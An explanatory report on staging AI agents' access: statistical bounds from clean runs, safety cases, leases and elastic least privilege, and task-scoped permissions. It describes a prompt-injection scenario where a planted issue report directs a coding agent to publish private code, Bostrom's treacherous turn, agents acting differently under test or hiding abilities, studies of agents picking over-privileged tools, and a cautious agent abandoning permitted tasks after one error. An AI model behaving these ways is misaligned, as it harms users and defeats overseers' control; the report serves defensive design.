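Some permissions are useful only together, such as seeing free slots in a calendar and booking them. An operator can reasonably grant these at the same time, but should be able to switch each off separately.

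### What official guidance says about phased rollout

The six agencies mentioned in the first section recommend deploying agents in steps, in guidance that CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that human oversight and understanding should keep up with the agent's independence. Operators should evaluate agents continuously to decide when to expand their scope and when to roll it back after failures.

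The guidance doesn't specify a number of tests or the length of a phase, and it lets operators choose whether to add permissions one at a time or together. It relies on evaluation to determine when access widens, but says that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. It concludes that the resulting gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The agencies therefore recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would have kept the shop's assistant from gaining access to customer records in week 2.

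Singapore published a broader framework in January 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as guidance on deploying agents responsibly, with technical and non-technical measures. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts as assessing and bounding risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls, and enabling users to take responsibility. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

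Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has performed reliably before. Anyone deciding whether to move to a wider stage is especially prone to this, because the main document they have is usually a record of reliable performance. They need some way to calculate how much that record supports.

### How much a clean record supports

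Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing on every task, and the tasks are independent, so that one result doesn't affect another. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs the bound is 3/300, or 1%, because an agent that fails on 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. At 1,000 tasks a week, that agent would fail about 10 times.

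| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate, with 1,000 tasks | Time to collect the runs at 1,000 a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 3 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 30 weeks |

The bound is an upper limit on the agent's failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be zero, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to distinguish zero from half a percent. The table also shows why short trials easily impress people. Collecting 300 clean runs takes two days, while collecting enough to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes more than half a year.

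A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so after one failure in 300 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.6%. An operator can't avoid this higher bound by fixing the immediate cause of each failure and restarting the count until 300 runs in a row are clean, because even an agent whose failure rate stays at 1% will eventually produce such a streak. The fair approach is to set the number of runs in advance and report every attempt.

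The acceptable rate depends on the kind of failure. The shop's 3,000 unsent replies contained no leaks, which supports an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the leak rate. At 50 replies a day, that still allows roughly one leaked record every three weeks. The shop might accept that rate for wrong delivery dates, but not for leaks, so the restriction on the lookup has to provide most of the protection.

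Real tasks are rarely independent either. If half of the 3,000 emails arrived during one postal strike and were about nearly the same question, they tested the assistant much less than 1,500 unrelated emails would have. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a study of how to assess software such as nuclear protection systems, calculates what happens when the assessor isn't sure that tests are independent.

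In the 2022 study's nuclear example, the assessor's confidence rises with each clean test but levels off at about θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the assessor's initial confidence that the software never fails and φ represents the doubt about independence. If θ is 0.5 and φ is 0.1, clean tests can't raise confidence above about 83%.

Attackers reword a message until it works, which completely violates the assumption behind the 3/n rule. The rule therefore applies to an agent's ordinary mistakes and is almost no use for estimating the risk of prompt injection.

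### From past operation to the next period

The 3/n rule uses only the test results and bounds a failure rate. An operator about to widen access often wants to know only the chance of getting through the next month without a serious failure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, developed a way to calculate this chance for self-driving vehicles. Fatalities are so rare that, under the 3/n rule, these vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than average American drivers. Nobody can drive that far before the first sale, so the researchers examine how much further operation a shorter safe record can justify.

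Their method begins with the assessor's confidence, before any operation, that the system has no dangerous fault and will never cause a mishap. Call this P. The system then completes some amount of operation, T, without a mishap. For a further amount of operation F, the chance of no mishap is at least the lowest value, over all possible failure rates q, of

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵀ⁺ᶠ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵀ]

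The calculation uses the worst q because the assessor doesn't know how a faulty system would behave. A system with a high q would probably have failed already, and one with an extremely low q would probably not fail in the next period either. The worst q is in between, where a fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon.

The result depends on the ratio of future to past operation. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that a record supports. The table below applies their ratios for 95% confidence to a system with 3,000 clean runs.

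| Initial confidence that the system never fails | Future operation supported, as a multiple of the past | After 3,000 clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.2 | 600 runs |
| 82% | 1 | 3,000 runs |
| 92% | 5 | 15,000 runs |
| 95% | 100 | 300,000 runs |

In the last row, the operator was already 95% confident before the runs and barely learned anything from them. The method is most useful in the middle rows, where a moderate initial belief and a clean record together justify a limited next step.

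One of their examples shows how to choose the size of each step. The decider has 80% initial confidence and requires 90% confidence of no mishap in each period, which allows each period up to three times as much driving as all the earlier periods combined. One test vehicle driving for a month without a mishap justifies three vehicles in the second month, and nine follow in the third. The record is then 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or a little over four months for the nine vehicles. The 90% applies to each period separately, so the risk over the whole programme can be higher than 10%, though under the model's assumptions it can't exceed the initial 20% doubt.

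A horizon lasts less time when use grows. A horizon of 15,000 runs lasts 15 weeks at 1,000 runs a week, but only three at 5,000. For a fleet that grows at a constant rate, Bishop and colleagues show that the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the past period, where k is the multiple in the table. With k = 5, a year of safe operation supports about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. If the factory doubles production after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 5.8. An operator who gives an agent ten times as much work has therefore widened its access in a sense, even if its permissions stay the same.

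The method depends on several assumptions:

- The system and the way people use it stay the same.
- Future tasks come from the same mix as past tasks, and failures are independent.
- There has been no mishap so far. A single one removes all the confidence the method provides.
- The assessor has good reasons for the initial confidence.

The last of these is a serious obstacle for AI agents, since nobody can justify 82% confidence that a language model will never make a harmful mistake. Bishop and colleagues don't claim such confidence for self-driving cars on public roads either, but they consider it plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled settings such as mines and factories. The closest equivalent in the shop is the software that restricts the lookup to one customer, which is short enough for someone to check thoroughly. The operator should apply the method only to that software,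 not to the model.

The paper also offers a weaker starting point, which is confidence that the failure rate is below some very small number. This gives nearly the same results over periods short enough that the remaining failure rate adds little risk.

The other obstacle is that the system changes. According to Bishop and colleagues, a record from before an upgrade still counts if someone can show that the upgrade didn't make the system less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that makes this kind of argument formally. A new permission is a different sort of change because it adds new ways to fail.

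### Actions that were impossible before

A clean record under narrow access is little evidence about actions the agent couldn't take. By week 5, the shop's assistant may have written 5,000 drafts without causing a leak, but it had never sent an email. The number of trials for sending email safely is therefore zero, and 3/n gives no bound.

Some of the record does carry over. The drafts show how well the assistant understands customers and how often it gets a delivery date wrong. But the shop has to count corrections rather than complaints. While staff read every draft, they fixed the bad ones before customers saw them, so the number of complaints reflected the work of the assistant and the staff together. If staff corrected 1% of drafts and then stop reading them, 10 in every 1,000 emails will be bad, even if no customer had complained before.

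The incoming mail may change as well. An attacker gains little by manipulating an assistant that can only write drafts, but much more once it can send data out, so widening access can bring in hostile messages that were absent from the earlier record. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict a winter's. The same problem arises here, because the operator's decision to widen access can itself change the conditions the assistant faces.

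All this applies to a system that behaves the same way regardless of its situation. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a worse possibility, which he called the "treacherous turn". An AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they would restrict it or shut it down if it misbehaved. That reason disappears once it is strong enough that they can't stop it. Developers who release a system because it behaved well in confinement would then be relying on a test that both safe and unsafe systems pass.

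A calculation with invented numbers shows why more testing wouldn't help. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 90% chance that an agent is safe, a 9% chance that it is careless and fails on 1% of tasks, and a 1% chance that it behaves well only until it gets wider access. A careless agent has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, while the other two kinds are certain to do so. After 300 tasks without a failure, the chance that the agent is careless has fallen from 9% to about 0.5%. The chance that it is behaving well only until it gets wider access has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, and 30,000 more successful tasks would hardly change it.

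Bostrom's argument requires a system that has goals beyond its present task, understands that people are restricting or watching it, and consistently keeps up good behaviour. There is now some evidence for parts of this. The Australian Signals Directorate states that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, and that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities and intentions. It also gives a less dramatic explanation, which is that developers optimise agents to do well on important tests, so agents can learn to behave differently in situations that resemble a test. Such an agent needs no long-term plan, but the operator has the same problem because its test results don't describe how it behaves at work.

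This means that an operator can't treat good behaviour under observation as direct evidence of good behaviour when unobserved. It doesn't show that today's agents are waiting for wider access before they misbehave.

### Trying out the new access

The most direct answer to the objection is to let the agent use the new access where it can't do harm. The shop can build a copy of its system with invented customers and a mail server that delivers nothing outside the copy. The assistant can then send thousands of replies, and testers can attack it with planted instructions. These runs are real trials of sending, so the count is no longer zero.

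Such a trial is informative only if the agent treats it like ordinary work. The operator can use old customer emails with the names changed, and run the same tasks with and without signs that they are a test. If the agent behaves better when the signs are present, the operator should distrust its other test results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI made a similar recommendation in September 2026, that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. These checks can catch an agent that reacts to obvious signs, but not one that hides its recognition.

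The isolation also needs testing. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on sandboxes alone. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment and reach the live internet.

An observe-only trial comes closer to real conditions. The assistant handles today's mail with a send function that appears to work, but software records each attempt and delivers nothing. Staff answer the customers as before and compare their replies with the assistant's. The shop can therefore test the assistant on real messages, including real attacks, at no risk to customers. The trial can't show what happens after a reply, such as how the assistant handles an angry customer who writes back. The assistant may also detect that its messages never have any effect.

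Operators can test monitoring in a similar way. Before restoring access to a long-running model it had paused, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. Because the test used known incidents, it is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

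The agent eventually has to use the access in real work, and the operator can limit the exposure at first. If the assistant sends at most 50 replies a day, each with one customer's data, and someone checks the log daily, a fault can expose about 50 records before anyone notices. The cap holds whether the cause is carelessness, an attack or a treacherous turn, so it is useful even when the evidence about the agent is poor.

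Good behaviour at a small exposure is less convincing as evidence for a large one, because an agent waiting for a better opportunity would also behave well with 50 replies a day. OpenAI faced a related problem in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used smaller runs in the meantime to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Smaller runs are a sensible place to find problems, but the largest run might produce abilities that the smaller ones didn't.

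The case for a wider stage shouldn't rest entirely on how the agent has behaved. It should also include restrictions that would hold if the agent behaved badly, and some of these may have to stay in place as upper limits on its access.

### Safety cases

Safety-critical industries combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Anthropic has adopted a definition from the UK AI Safety Institute, under which the argument must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A new permission changes the environment, so the old safety case no longer covers the system, and its author has to identify which parts of the argument still hold.

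The shop's safety case could be short. Its claim would be that the assistant won't disclose one customer's data to another while it answers up to 50 delivery emails a day. The argument would be that the lookup opens only the sender's records, that the closure contains no other route, and that the alert would catch a leak if both of those failed. The tests and the alert drill would be the evidence.

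Writing the argument out helps a critic find its assumptions. One assumption here is that the shop knows who wrote the email. But an attacker can forge a customer's address as the sender and set a different address for replies. If the assistant looks up the customer by the first address and replies to the second, the attacker can obtain that customer's data even though the lookup passes every test. Testing with more ordinary emails would not have revealed this problem.

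The task is much harder for advanced AI models. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and says a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. It still wants a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases in the training of its most advanced models. The Indian Express reports that its guidelines cover training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. They recommend storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and using a live monitor that can pause a run before it causes harm. However, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning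 and leave out the use of models inside and outside the company. They therefore fall well short of requiring a complete safety case before any training run may continue.

By November OpenAI had gone further, writing that it had introduced safety cases as a process. It described three stages for a model: research in sealed environments, use by its own employees, and release to outside users. Moving to the next stage requires a safety review. During research, when the company knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. As a model gains access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Each review considers whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

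This is a real staged plan, but the company that describes it also writes the standards and makes the decisions. An internal advisory group may review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders can't yet judge from the company's description whether the evidence at any stage was sufficient.

OpenAI has since argued for standards that also apply to its competitors. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. It cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common rules. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested comparing models partly by perplexity, which measures how accurately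 a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity may help to compare capabilities, but two models with the same score can have very different access, so an operator would still need separate evidence for each new permission.

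## Granting access that is narrow and expires

Once the evidence supports a new permission, the operator still has to decide how broad it should be and when it should end. The two figures on excess access in the first section, one about scripts on GitHub and one about AI agents, measure quite different things.

### Evidence of over-granting

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test newly submitted code. The researchers argue that most of this work requires only reading the code, but 99.8% of the workflows could also change it. An outsider could run their own code in 23.7% of the workflows by proposing a change to the repository.

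The excess came largely from a default setting. GitHub gave every workflow write access unless the developer restricted it, whereas its rival GitLab didn't let scripts change the code it hosted unless the developer arranged it. The 99.8% figure therefore suggests that hardly anyone narrows a broad default, not that developers considered what each script needed and were almost always wrong. The figure is from 2022 and may not describe GitHub today.

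Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested what agents do with excess access. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios gave an agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were ordinary, and three had wider powers or bypassed a safeguard. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager in the staff records and could either use the normal HR system or write directly to the database. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

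Yang and colleagues counted a scenario against the agent if it used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, did it in 64.9%. Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two.

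General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that targeted over-privileged tool use worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

The original count also misses some unnecessary uses of powerful tools. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in October. They also counted agents that used a powerful tool after each ordinary one had failed once. These uses were unnecessary because every ordinary tool worked on the second attempt. Kimi K2.5's rate was 18.0% by the original count and 87.3% by the wider one.

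### Standing access, task-scoped access and leases

An agent with standing access keeps its permissions until someone withdraws them. With task-scoped access, it gets only the permissions that one task needs and loses them when the task ends. A lease grants access that expires after a set time, whether or not the task is finished. The shop could give its support assistant access to order records in any of these ways.

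| | Standing access | Task-scoped access | Lease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the assistant can read | All orders | The orders of the customer who wrote in | Whatever the lease covers |
| When access ends | When somebody withdraws it | When the assistant has replied | After 60 minutes |
| How it tends to go wrong | Nobody withdraws it | The system misjudges what the task needs | Time runs out before the work is done |

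Task scoping and leases work best together. A task that gets stuck can keep its permissions for days if they have no time limit, and a one-hour lease on the whole order database is still far too broad for answering one email.

Microsoft recommends giving each agent a permanent identity with a minimal role, and setting a time limit on any extra permissions so that the agent returns to its minimal role when the job is done. Microsoft also warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. A calendar reminder to withdraw access isn't an expiry mechanism, because the access continues if nobody acts on the reminder.

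Suppose an agent needs write access for six minutes a day. Leases that fit the work exactly would give it that access for 42 of the 10,080 minutes in a week, whereas a standing grant would give it access the whole time. With leases, someone who steals the agent's credential at a random moment would find write access on it about 0.4% of the time instead of always. Leases help less against prompt injection, because the agent reads a planted instruction while it is working, which is also when it is most likely to hold the extra permissions.

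Scopes and leases cannot determine whether a particular action is right, so Surapani and colleagues argue for checking every tool call against what the user delegated, rather than relying on a broad credential from the start of the session. They consider the lack of these checks, and of limits on combined access, the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a system called elastic least privilege, in which an agent's access expands for a task and then returns to its resting size. The agent pays for extra access from a budget. Software called an issuer hands out the credentials, keeps the budget and enforces three boundaries:

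- The baseline is the access the agent holds at rest, free of charge.
- The envelope is the most it can obtain without its owner changing the policy.
- The ceiling forbids certain actions and combinations outright, whatever the budget. In the main example, it rules out deleting repositories, making administrative changes and breaking the three-property rule.

#### What extra access costs

Each permission above the baseline has a weight. Reading counts 1, writing counts 3, and administering, which means changing settings or other people's access, counts 9. The issuer adds up the weights and multiplies the total by a factor that rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination:

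cost per minute = (sum of the weights) × 1/(1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the combination's properties that the agent has already had during the session. For the three-property rule, the factor is as follows.

| Properties present | φ | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | Infinite, so the issuer refuses |

The factor applies to every permission the agent holds above its baseline, so a new permission that brings the agent closer to a forbidden combination also raises the charge for the earlier ones. An agent therefore can't reduce its charges by collecting a dangerous set one small request at a time, which is how permission creep usually produces such a set.

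A permission's effects last for the rest of the session, even after the permission ends. An agent that has read private code still has that code in its working memory, so ending its read access doesn't make it safe to let the agent publish in the same session.

Repeated requests cost more. In the example settings, each earlier request, even one the issuer refused, adds a surcharge of 25% of the normal price to the next request, and each surcharge halves every 30 minutes. A permission requested immediately after four others would cost twice the normal price.

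The maximum lease is 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight, so an agent can read for up to an hour, write for up to 20 minutes and administer for just under seven. If the agent returns a permission early, that permission immediately stops using up the budget. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all permissions above the baseline.

The budget in the example holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover all the agent's extra access for the next ten minutes. Otherwise, the request goes to the owner, who can approve an additional allowance that the agent can use only for the requested permissions.

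Charging for access is an old idea. In 2004, the advisory group JASON suggested measuring risk in tokens, with one token worth a day's access to one document by an average person with Secret clearance. The designers of later schemes for office staff worried that budget decisions would burden people, and that people would use up their allowance before it expired. An agent can compare prices at every step without getting tired. But Parkinson and colleagues point out that it also has no fear of an audit and no inherent reason to save, so the issuer has to enforce the budget.

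#### Fixing a build

The main example is a coding agent whose user maintains a public repository. Its baseline access lets it read the public list of reported problems. Strangers write these reports, so the agent has one of the three properties, untrusted input, from the start.

At minute 40, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build. The agent requests permission to read the code, which uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. At minute 46, it finds the fault and requests write access. Because writing to a public repository lets the agent send data out, the factor rises from 1.5 to 3, and the two permissions together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The increase for making a second request brings this to about 14. At minute 52, the agent finishes and gives both permissions back.

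| Minutes | Access above the baseline | Cost per minute | Cost of the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 to 46 | Read | 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write | 14 | 84 |
| Total | | | 93 |

If the agent had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 12 × 20 = 240 units. The agent would also have held write access for 20 minutes instead of six.

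Most of the saving comes from giving the permissions back. An agent that requested both at minute 40 and returned them at minute 52 would have used 144 units. Reading first saves only another 51 units. An operator who wants a simpler system could therefore get much of the benefit from early release alone.

#### An attack on the same agent

Later the agent summarises the problem reports in another public repository, and one report contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92, the agent requests read access to one private repository a minute. It now has both untrusted input and sensitive data, so the factor is 3, and the surcharge grows with each request. The total charge rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute.

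At minute 96, the agent tries to publish through the public repository. The issuer refuses because this would complete the forbidden combination. At minute 100, the agent doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth private repository. Its owner gets one message, which eventually covers requests for 22 private repositories, although the task only involves summarising public reports. The budget runs out just after minute 110, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. At minute 125 it tries to publish again, and the issuer refuses because the session still counts as holding private data.

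The ceiling prevented the theft in this example. The budget limited how many private repositories the agent could read and for how long, and it produced a warning that was hard to mistake for routine work.

#### Limits on exposure and limits on harm

These examples come from a short simulation with numbers chosen to make the mechanism visible. They aren't experimental results. Parkinson and colleagues present the system as a proposal and leave building the issuer to future research.

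The budget guarantees a limit on exposure, which is the weight of the extra permissions multiplied by the time the agent holds them. Over any period, exposure can't exceed the budget at the start, plus the refill, plus any additional allowance from the owner. Without any additional allowance, the limit for one day is at most 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 units. With the factor at 3, this would allow up to 2,600 minutes of reading a private repository, or somewhat less with the surcharge, though copying a repository may take seconds.

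The proposal therefore limits exposure but not harm. Parkinson and colleagues accept this, and recommend that any permission whose misuse would be irreversible either fall under the ceiling or require approval each time.

The guarantee also depends on the issuer controlling every way the agent can act, and the ceiling depends on someone labelling each tool's properties correctly. This system therefore has the same weakness as an inventory, which becomes unreliable when someone leaves out details such as a tool's own database password or an outward channel.

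The weights don't account for confidentiality. Reading medical records and reading a lunch menu both have a weight of 1, and only the "sensitive data" label distinguishes them. An operator with several levels of confidentiality would need more than these three weights. The researchers admit the absolute values are arbitrary and say their order matters more.

Even a well-built system would sometimes hinder legitimate work. A programmer who wants to move private code into a public repository would need an exception or a trusted step that cleans the code first. An attacker could also stop the agent's real work by making it use up its budget, though this would do much less harm than a leak.

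### Whether agents respond to the cost

The budget works even if the agent ignores it, but the saving in the build example depended on the agent choosing the plan that used less of it. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether agents would make that choice. They added a note to each tool's description in the 544 scenarios that gave the kind of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In some runs they also instructed the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating, but the agent could ignore both the notes and the instructions.

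The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model that often chose powerful tools, show the pattern.

| What the agent got | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used one only afterwards | Finished without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% |
| Costs | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| The instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% |

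Showing the costs halved the early use of powerful tools, but in most of those runs the agent only delayed using one. Showing the costs together with the instruction more than doubled the share of tasks that the agent finished safely, though it still used a powerful tool in 39% of the scenarios where it never needed one.

The researchers also tried notes of the same length that gave each tool's response time. These didn't reduce early use on any of the eight models, so the earlier reduction came from the information about privilege rather than the extra text. On GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone led to more safe completions than the instruction with costs, so an operator should test the combination on its own model.

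These conditions were favourable because the costs separated ordinary from powerful tools perfectly in every scenario. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, two small models still responded to them. This helps if some costs are wrong, but it also means that an attacker who can edit the costs may be able to steer the agent.

The study covers only part of the elastic proposal, since it had no enforced budget, no leases and no charge for unused permissions. Its results support showing costs to agents as an easy addition to enforced limits, but give no reason to relax those limits.

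### Working out what a task needs

Task-scoped access is practical only if software can work out which permissions each task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (September 2026), independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan tested whether it can.

Noyan used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it required. Noyan weighted the riskiest permissions 3, the middle group 2 and the least risky 1, so an agent with all 15 had a total weight of 31.

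One arrangement limited each agent to its department's permissions. The other added a classifier, a small language model that predicted from the task description which permissions the task needed. The agent received only the predicted permissions that its department also allowed. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the remaining 100.

| Arrangement | Average weight granted per task | Weight removed |
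| --- | --- | --- |
| Every permission | 31 | 0% |
| Department limits | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Department limits and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% |

The 84.4% reduction is relative to an agent that holds every permission in the company, which few operators would allow on purpose. Relative to department limits, which are closer to normal practice, the classifier still removed 78.3%.

However, the measure counts every removal as a success, even if the task needed the permission, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier alone removed a needed permission from 21% of tasks, and adding the department limits raised this to 23%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use that fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission. With 100 test tasks, an observed rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 30%, so chance is unlikely to explain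 why the classifier missed the standard.

The standard also required a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that on average at least 90% of the grants of each permission had to be necessary. Noyan tested his own classifier and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, at several degrees of strictness, and neither met both requirements at any setting.

| Classifier and setting | Tasks missing a needed permission | Unneeded weight granted per task |
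| --- | --- | --- |
| Noyan's, strictest | 27% | 0.42 |
| Noyan's, recommended | 21% | 0.53 |
| Noyan's, loosest | 16% | 0.97 |
| Haiku, strictest | 22% | 0.67 |
| Haiku, at Noyan's recommended setting | 14% | 0.91 |
| Haiku, loosest | 10% | 2.88 |

Fewer failures came with more excess access. With Haiku, reducing the failures from 14% to 10% more than tripled the unneeded weight.

Better definitions of the permissions might help more than a better classifier. One permission, reading the database, accounted for 34% of the unneeded weight under Noyan's recommended setting. It covers both harmless and confidential tables, so the classifier can't grant access to one kind without the other. Noyan suggests splitting it by sensitivity. The missing permissions are harder to fix, because those errors were spread almost evenly over twelve of the fifteen permissions.

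Noyan also tested rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and making web requests. When he applied them to everything a department was allowed to do, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which never used both permissions in a pair. An agent with broad standing access always holds both, so the rule blocks it even when the task is harmless. Checking the pair only when the agent tries to use the second permission should avoid most of these failures, though Noyan hasn't tested this. The ceiling in elastic least privilege is similar because it is based on what the agent has held during the session, not everything it might request.

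All the test tasks were legitimate, so the experiment provides no evidence about attacks. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker can alter the task description. This would matter in the shop, where each task arrives as an email from a stranger. The shop shouldn't let the classifier treat the email as the task description. It could define a few kinds of enquiry and fix the permissions for each, so that a misleading email could at worst be sorted into the wrong kind.

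### How narrow grants create pressure for broad ones

If an operator runs 1,000 tasks a week and 21% of them lack a permission, 210 tasks either fail or produce a request. At three minutes each, answering the requests takes more than ten hours a week. Meeting Noyan's standard would still leave up to 100 such tasks. The quickest way to stop the requests is to grant the missing permissions permanently. The person answering them has a strong incentive to do so, because they deal with the failures every day, while the excess access causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

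Agents can add to the pressure. The errors in the tool experiments were temporary faults, but a refused permission also looks like a failed call to an agent. If an operator narrows the ordinary tools and leaves a powerful one connected, the agent may well switch to the powerful one. This is only a reasonable guess, because none of these studies tested refusals, but it suggests that the operator should disconnect the powerful tool before narrowing the ordinary ones.

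A cautious agent doesn't solve the problem either. In the October experiment, without any instruction or cost, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed the task in only 19.9% of scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Stopping is safest if the error is genuine, but a team that needs the work done could easily conclude that the agent needs more access when a second attempt would have been enough. An operator should therefore find out why a task failed before granting more access.

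Parkinson and colleagues propose handling this pressure through a review. If an agent leases the same permission in a large enough share of its recent tasks, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. It also suggests removing baseline permissions that the agent no longer uses. They stress that frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission, not that it can safely hold it all the time, and that an organisation may forbid permanent access that it would accept for a few minutes. They concede that permission creep could still happen through these reviews.

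Another drawback of moving a permission into the baseline is that neither the budget nor the exposure limit counts baseline access. Suppose the owner of the coding agent gets tired of requests to fix the build and makes write access to the public repository permanent. The agent now holds a permission of weight 3 for all 1,440 minutes of the day, which is 4,320 units of exposure that the budget no longer counts.

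It also starts every session with two of the three properties, untrusted input and an outward channel. Reading private code would add the third, and having all three is forbidden, so the issuer would refuse any request to read it, even for a task unrelated to the public repository. The owner would have to remove write access from the baseline or give the private work to a separate agent.

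## Why human approval weakens as a limit

When an owner makes write access permanent, an auditor can find that decision, but an approval requirement can stop working without anyone deciding anything. In the shop's first weeks, a staff member read each of the assistant's drafts before sending it. Suppose that by week 5 the same person glances at the customer's name and clicks "send" after two seconds. The settings page still lists human approval, and the log still shows a named person approving every message. But nobody is checking the contents, so the assistant can in effect send whatever it writes.

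### How an approval requirement lapses

The person approving requests often becomes less attentive. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast tool. These are self-reports, so the true figures are probably higher.

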